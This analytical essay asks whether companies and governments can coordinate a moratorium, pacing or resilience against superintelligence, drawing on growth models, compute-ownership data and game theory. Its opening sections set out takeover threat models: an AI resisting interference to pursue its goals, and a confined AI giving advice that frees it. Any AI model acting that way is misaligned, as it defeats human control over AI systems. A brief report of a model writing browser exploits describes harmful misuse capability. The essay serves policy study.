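# Can many independent actors together prevent a superintelligence catastrophe?

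## What is the feared catastrophe, and why might preventing it need many actors?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but some companies aim to. Some researchers fear that such a system could escape human control and then kill everyone, or leave people alive but with no say over their future. This fear predates those companies. The companies that might build superintelligence and the governments that might stop them are decentralised actors, meaning they decide for themselves and obey no common authority.

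### From a better machine to a runaway

The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people had a machine good enough at design, they could have it design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would follow, which might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. The usual form of the argument comes from his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good was mostly hopeful. He wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was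 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1970, he suggested in *Some future social repercussions of computers* that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that anyone could meet Good's condition. By the singularity he meant runaway progress beyond human control, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought confining the machine would fail because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise advice that seemed helpful but would also set it free. He expected built-in rules to fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and people competing with each other would choose the more capable one.

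Vinge also expected little from laws. He wrote that even if every government were in deadly fear of the outcome, work would continue, because the economic and military advantage was so large that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He treated this as nearly self-evident. His claim is more about human rivalry than about machines, and anyone proposing collective restraint has to show that it is wrong, or at least not always right.

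Later writers filled in the steps between a runaway and a disaster. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes the best-known version, which he credits to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems become able to improve AI, each generation speeds up the next, and superintelligence arrives within days or months, or at most a few years.
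2. Because the jump is so quick, the project that makes it has no close rival, and its system can overpower everyone else.
3. High intelligence does not guarantee good aims. A system could pursue almost any goal with great skill (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Certain means serve nearly every goal, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on (instrumental convergence).
5. A system whose aims differ from human ones therefore has reason to stop people from interfering, and after step 2 it has the power to do so.

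Much of the danger depends on how fast AI improves. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) gives several reasons why handing AI research to AI would be dangerous in itself. AI capabilities would advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond. A single system with bad aims could corrupt every system it helped to build. Each new release would be a bigger jump, so people would lose the chance to learn from mishaps with moderately powerful AI. A developer's lead of a few months over a rival would become a much wider gap in capability.

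### Would the growth last?

Thorstad disputes the first step. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come near human intelligence, but he doubts that rapid growth would then continue through several orders of magnitude, since most rapid growth flattens out. For example, population growth has slowed, although a well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would reach infinity in 2026.

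Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict a runaway, and gives reasons to think they cannot meet it. Good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, and the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth does not speed up at all, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Heat, cost and the size of atoms limit improvements in chips. Intelligence also seems to rise far more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but Thorstad thinks few readers would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He would prefer that attention go to problems with stronger evidence,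 such as bias.

The most direct reply accepts that ideas get harder to find and denies that this settles the matter. A standard equation from growth economics, which Ord works through, shows how that can be. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher, λ (at most 1) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β (above 0) allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed human workforce, A grows more slowly than an exponential. If the researchers are AI systems instead, labour is computing power times software efficiency, L = C · A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, that exponent is above 1, and A goes to infinity in finite time, even though C is constant and ideas keep getting harder to find.

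Ord does not think the infinite version is likely, because it would require the time for each loop, from an AI to its improved successor, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Some loops take seconds, but better training methods take months and new chip-making machinery takes decades. He finds it more plausible that growth would accelerate for a while, settle into a fast exponential and then level off. This partly supports Thorstad's position. Yet even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would pack a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers. The paper *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that a short burst of change large enough to matter for safety is still credible.

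So the main question is how much AI would have to improve before it became dangerous. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. If that much progress is enough to make AI dangerous, his objection doesn't address the fear. He replies that anyone who expects catastrophe from a less powerful AI still has to show how it could destroy humanity or permanently curtail its potential, and that nobody has yet done so in enough detail. For comparison, he notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would likely fall far short of such a catastrophe. It is fair to ask for this detail, though an argument that lacks it may still be right.

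By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research, and outsiders had begun to measure the effect. The main evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Ben Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of the speedup is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated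 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The team found no strong diminishing returns so far, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is evidence against Thorstad's view in the short run, but weaker evidence in the long run. Thorstad had already objected to arguments that extrapolate decades of growth from a single point on the curve, and Ord agrees that no measurement over a limited stretch can confirm or rule out an explosion.

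The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human ones with no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) extrapolates to superintelligence within a year by assuming that the acceleration compounds, but she calls that extrapolation naive.

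These dates are uncertain. The same group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The group then erred in the other direction. Less than three months before the November update, even its most aggressive model gave a probability of under 4% to an acceleration as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer. A forecast that moves so far largely because of one report about one company could move back. Still, anyone trying to arrange restraint among rivals has to plan for the early dates, because an agreement reached after a runaway would be useless.

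### One power at the top, or many

In the five-step argument, humanity loses control to a single system. That outcome is one kind of singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can block any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several actors hold power and none can impose its will on the rest.

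People could lose control in a multipolar world even if no single system can seize everything and no machine rebels. Firms might let AI systems run their purchasing, then their hiring, then their strategy, because firms that refuse fall behind. Armies and ministries might do the same to keep up with their rivals. Eventually, people may no longer understand the decisions that govern them, and nobody could take those decisions back without losing to a competitor who has not. Vinge's remark about built-in rules describes one part of this process, in which competition favors the less restrained machine. Bostrom argues more generally that there is no firm reason to expect evolutionary pressure to push in desirable directions, and he counts the power to redirect it among the advantages of a singleton.

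Bostrom lists other advantages of a singleton. The main one is an end to arms races, which may be impossible to stop while there are many independent agencies at the top level. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a divided world, people can leave a badly run state, its neighbours can overtake it, and better ideas can filter in from abroad. Trying to create a singleton by force, against powerful rivals, would also be dangerous. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. People who fear a singleton nearly as much as a runaway superintelligence can hope that many actors will manage to do the necessary part of a singleton's work without becoming one.

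Thorstad notes that if growth is slower than the five-step argument assumes, rivals have more time to compete for power and humanity has more time to react. That makes a takeover by one machine less likely, but it also leaves more developers competing, so more actors would have to behave well.

### The gain is private and the damage is shared

Safety from such a catastrophe is what economists call a public good. Everyone benefits from it, including those who did nothing to provide it, and one person's safety doesn't reduce another's. People tend to supply too little of such goods, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion by releasing a powerful system a year early, and that the haste would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But if the developer and its owners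 would bear only a hundredth of the damage, their own expected loss is $1 billion, so releasing early still makes financial sense for them.

Holding back looks just as bad to an individual developer. A developer that waits bears the whole loss of revenue and rank, but gets the same small share of the added safety as everyone else. If a rival takes its place, waiting may not have made anyone safer.

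Extinction doesn't fully fit this picture, because the racer would die along with everyone else. A racer who expected that outcome would have a selfish reason to stop. So the problem is worst where racers think the danger is small, or believe that somebody else will take the same risk whatever they do. The question of when a rival benefits from holding back belongs to game theory.

### Three things to agree on

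Actors who want to avoid the catastrophe could coordinate on a moratorium, on pacing, or on resilience to superintelligence. A moratorium is an agreed halt to building superintelligence until stated conditions are met. Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm, limit it and recover. Most current proposals concern moratoriums or pacing. Ord mentions bans on certain ways of using AI to improve AI, compulsory pauses at set levels of capability, and limits on how much capability may rise in a month. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or substantial pacing, ideally starting with an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

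These aims require different amounts of cooperation. A single capable holdout can defeat a moratorium. Pacing can tolerate some holdouts, because an actor far behind the leaders can continue for a while without speeding up the most advanced work. Resilience requires the least agreement, because a hospital can secure its computers regardless of what a hospital across the border does.

Resilience also depends the most on how the catastrophe would arrive. If flawed systems spread over years, people can find the weak points and repair them. If AI went from manageable to overwhelming within a few months, people would have almost nothing to practise on, so the case for relying on defences is much stronger if Thorstad is right about growth. Pacing could partly compensate by slowing that growth, but the extra time helps only if somebody uses it for safety research or to improve the defences.

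## How many actors would have to take part?

In late 2026, stopping the first superintelligence would depend on roughly two dozen companies and a handful of governments, not all of which would have to agree. That number is growing, because each year it takes less computing to reach any given ability. Controlling what people do with models that anyone can already download would involve far more actors, and even thousands would be an underestimate.

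### Where the number is small

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. Samsung and Intel are its nearest rivals, and SMIC in China makes chips for Huawei with older machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that these chips need. The main designers are Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, which brings the total to about a dozen companies. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks these designers' chips from sale to owner. If either ASML or TSMC stopped work, most of the supply of new chips would eventually stop, but neither company can recall the chips already in use.

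Ownership of the chips is nearly as concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data omit some owners, so the true share may differ somewhat. Google alone holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

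According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers, meaning the organisations that train models at or near the highest level of ability, do not own the chips they use. An owner could therefore cut off a developer that broke an agreement. But an agreement among the five big owners would not cover the other 29% of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers combined, so the smaller owners together had roughly two to three times as much as OpenAI was using. Their chips are scattered and mostly busy with other work, so nobody could easily gather them for one project.

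Epoch AI lists five best-resourced frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the laboratories inside Google and Meta. Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The leading group is smaller. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had models within three points of the top score of 169 on Epoch's general index of ability (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says that only OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace, although hundreds of AI start-ups have raised $100 million or more.

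Many more organisations release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify, but few of them affect how strong the best open model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models and found that only 23 had beaten every earlier open model. It names four companies that were releasing models close behind the frontier in mid-2026, all of them Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai and MiniMax. Amazon has since joined them with a model called Ergo. So perhaps ten organisations train models within about six months of the best, and nearly all are in the United States or China.

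### Where it runs to thousands

While a developer keeps its weights private, it can restrict who uses the model, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer do any of these. Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy and remove the safeguards, and nobody keeps a record of who has one. An agreement on how a published model is used would need the consent of everyone who might misuse it, which is impossible to get.

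This already matters for hacking. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and used them to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Anyone with the model and a modest budget could try the same.

Running a model is much easier than training a better one. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can attack a browser with it, but is no nearer to having the computing power of a frontier developer. The thousands who modify and deploy models therefore matter a great deal for misuse and resilience, but much less for who builds superintelligence first. That would change if somebody published a model able to do AI research by itself. A small group could then use the model in place of a research staff and would lack only the chips.

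### How far behind are the open models?

The lag between closed and open models determines how soon the thousands get what a few companies have today. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open model on an index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, since the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases had similar lags, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

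Other measures of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The lag is longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry from October 2026, found that the best open model matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart give the underlying scores: GLM-5.3 had 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leaders had reached 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, similarly found that the preceding version, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open model at hacking when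 it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American models.

Benchmarks may also make open models look closer to the best closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. The private tests are probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test and public questions can leak into the training data. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Three months is therefore a low estimate, and the real lag could be closer to a year. Even a year is too short for anybody to rely on a dangerous ability staying with a few companies.

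### What it costs to join

Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is so hard to get that it was possible to limit how many states had the weapons. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent. The core techniques are well known, and rivals, especially states, can match the most advanced systems within months. Advanced chips are the nearest thing to uranium, but a project needs fewer of them each year to get the same result.

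The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many people outside the companies had assumed that the leading models of 2026 used well over that number. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, not just more computing.

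Kaplan's disclosure worried people who hope to enforce an agreement by watching large groups of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most such plans, and another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had thought. A third user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the claim covered most of the year's Claude models, not all. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest line of models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that even with this year's better methods a rival would need about 10^26 to match the first of them. If so, matching the very best models still takes a great deal of computation, and Kaplan's disclosure is better evidence of how little is needed to build slightly weaker ones.

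The price also keeps falling. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, meaning that it takes a sixth as much computing to reach the same ability. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 operations today. After t years it takes 10^26 / 6^t. That reaches 10^24 when 6^t = 100, so

t = ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years

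If an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 of these chips 29 days. A run of 10^24 operations would take 1,000 of them the same time. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen, 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion and 1,000 would cost about $31 million. Few organisations can spend $3 billion on chips. Hundreds of AI start-ups could afford $31 million, as could many universities, banks and government agencies, and any of them could rent the chips for much less.

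The result depends heavily on the rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three slower estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the required computing halves every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses that it falls about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues, who looked only at open models, estimate about threefold a year.

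| Estimate | Gain per year | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Amodei | 4× | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI | 2.8× | 2.2 | 4.4 |

So hundreds of organisations might be able to afford today's frontier abilities between mid-2029 and mid-2031. That is well after 2027, the forecast date for superhuman AI researchers, but early in the life of a treaty meant to last for decades.

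### Why small developers may not get the full discount

These rates may overstate how quickly smaller projects are becoming able to build advanced AI, for several reasons. One is that some improvements help large projects more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing used, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models was much slower.

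Another is secrecy. Leading companies no longer publish their best methods, so a newcomer has to rediscover them, hire someone who knows them, or steal them. According to IT之家, Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers. If it is right, even other large companies could not yet train as capable a model with 10^26 operations as Anthropic can.

The final training run is also a small part of what a leading AI company spends. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that went on serving customers, but a company at the frontier also pays for thousands of experiments, many of which fail. A follower can skip some of these experiments because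 it knows what works, and it can train its model on a stronger model's answers. Nobody can do either for an ability that does not exist yet. The falling price is therefore a much better guide to who can copy an existing ability than to who can be first with a new one.

The rate could also be too low. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models, before the later stages of training, predict text from the company's own code. Since early 2026 their error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may explain some of that, so it doesn't measure efficiency alone. But if AI is now speeding up the search for better algorithms, past averages will understate future progress.

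Small actors could also pool their chips over the internet. Chips in a data centre exchange results after every training step, and an ordinary connection is far too slow for that. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 30 contributors on three continents. Each site trained its own copy of the model for a hundred steps and then sent the others a compressed summary of the changes, which cut the traffic about 400-fold. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took 6 × 10^22 operations, about 1,700 times less than 10^26. Later projects have been larger, but none has produced a frontier model. Even if training became six times more efficient each year, it would take about four years for a run the size of INTELLECT-1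 to match what 10^26 operations can do now. Pooling is therefore more of a problem for finding and counting chips than for counting the actors at the frontier.

### How long would a partial halt last?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States alone stopped work toward superintelligence, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to extend to all countries, though they expect a coalition led by these two could bring in or restrain nearly everyone else.

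The six-month figure looks about right, or slightly generous, given how close Kimi K3.1 Pro came to the frontier a year later. But followers move fast partly because the leaders show them what is possible, and once they catch up, they have to find their own way forward. Scher and colleagues note that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence. Their figures cover only how long a halt would keep its members ahead, and a catastrophe might come much later than the end of that lead, or not at all.

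A rough calculation supports the estimate of a couple of years. If the United States has 72% of the computing power and China has 10%, the rest of the world has 18%, a quarter of the American amount. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of computing power added each year is growing about 2.5-fold annually. If the total computing power in the rest of the world grew at that rate, it would reach the present American level in about a year and a half. In practice it would take longer, because American companies own many of the chips abroad, and a coalition that included the United States could withhold new ones.

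The longer a halt lasts, the more actors may have to take part. While the leading developers keep advancing, most others never catch up, and rising costs may even reduce their number. Anthropic's spending on computing, for example, grows about fourfold a year, which few can match. When the leaders stop, the others get closer as the cost of matching them falls. An agreement that needs ten signatories in its first year may need a hundred in its fifth, unless it also slows the spread of chips and algorithms. Pacing has a milder form of the same problem.

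### The few who could act may not want to

Needing only a few participants helps only if those few want to take part. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues in *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (2023) that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. This fits the figures above, since the two countries with over four-fifths of the computing power also expect to gain the most from leading. A country with no frontier developer and few chips shares the danger but has almost nothing to withhold. Adding a hundred such countries to an agreement would make it more legitimate but not much harder to break.

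The mismatch is only partial. McCandlish said that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended regulating large developers' models starting at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, and that the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company may ask for rules partly because it hopes they will burden its rivals more. Still, at least one of the few actors with real leverage has asked for a limit that would bind it, which is not what one would expect from Chesterman's argument.

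## When is it in a rival's interest to hold back?

Holding back from building superintelligence can be in a country's interest, but only if it and its rival both think a catastrophe would be much worse than losing to the other, and each is fairly sure the other is holding back too. If either thinks the danger is small, both will probably race.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case against expecting rivals to hold back in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, so a country a few months behind might never catch up. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that recognizes the dangers of AI will also recognize how much it could gain from AI. Each side would also know that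 the other could quickly break out of an agreement.

He also thinks racing can make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for safety research, a delay no country could risk in a close race.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar argument in October 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others had called for a prohibition on superintelligence. He noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence and over $53 billion of investment, so a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) makes the same objection to a bill in Congress, and adds that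 an American ban would leave the underlying risks in place.

This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it applies much less to stopping together. It also conflates two races. Beall (2025) told Congress that the United States and China are in both a familiar race for commercial and military advantage and a race to superintelligence, and a country could keep competing in the first while staying out of the second.

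The writer Hunter Ash makes an argument that does apply to stopping together. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, which makes deterrence possible. But building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back while its rival built one in secret could not retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50%.

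### Two games

People who think racing is unavoidable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In the table, the first number in each cell is our country's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
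| We race | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but not otherwise. Swapping the 3s and the 5s turns one game into the other.

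| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| We race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival races, a side still does best by racing too, but if the rival holds back, it does better by holding back. The game therefore has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), one where both sides hold back and one where both race. In each, neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

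Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, but only if the payoffs meet certain conditions. Whether they do depends on how a country values winning alone against nobody winning. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simple test. Let V be the value of winning with a superintelligence that stays under control, D the harm of a disaster, q the chance of disaster, and zero the value of nobody building anything. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth

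(1 − q)V − qD

This is negative when q is greater than V/(V + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make racing a mistake. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. Ash's figure of 50% is right only for someone who thinks a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

### How competition wears down safety

In the earliest well-known model of an AI race, no team can stay out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and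 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n on average. The two balance when

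s = μ/(e·n)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e·n), or zero if μ is at least e·n. More teams and more enmity therefore both raise the danger. The danger falls when capability counts for more, because cutting corners then gains a team less.

The next table applies the model's formulas to μ = 2, where differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the gain from dropping every precaution.

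| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger here because a team that sees a rival just behind it will cut precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. And when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is less likely to beat many others.

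This makes arms control harder, because an inspector who confirms that a rival is holding back may also find out how close behind it is. However, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites 2024 work by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager in which changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

### When would two states both pause?

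Roussel and colleagues add the option to pause, and let a catastrophe be worse than defeat. Two states each choose to pause or to race. Five quantities decide what they do:

- The capability gap Δ is the leader's head start. It is 0 for equal rivals.
- The winner's advantage W runs from 0, where losing costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The safety level s is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The 15% is a rough figure from surveys of AI researchers.
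- The uncertainty σ measures how easily luck can overturn a head start.
- The cost C is the harm of a catastrophe, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

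Take equal rivals, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Then B = 1.5, and racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. If the rival pauses, the choice is between

- pausing: 0.5
- racing: 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.695 − 0.1226C

Racing is better when C is below about 1.6. If the rival races, the choice is between

- pausing: 0.182 − 0.1226C
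- racing: 0.425 − 0.15C

Pausing is better only when C is above about 8.9. In general, if L is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, the two thresholds are

- to pause if the rival pauses: C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1
- to pause even if the rival races: C = sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

The thresholds produce four possible outcomes. In Preemption, both rivals race. For these equal rivals, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if both paused. In Trust, both pause if each expects the other to, and both race if not. In Safe Harmony, mutual pausing is the only stable outcome. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The first three rows below use settings that Roussel and colleagues chose to plot, and the last row gives one state a lead.

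| Setting | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| Equal, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | none | above 2.2 |
| Equal, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | none | above 5.9 |
| Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Pausing is easier if the winner's advantage would be short-lived, because the prize is then smaller. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the advantage would last. One reason is that a rival could steal the results, a point Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung repeat in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

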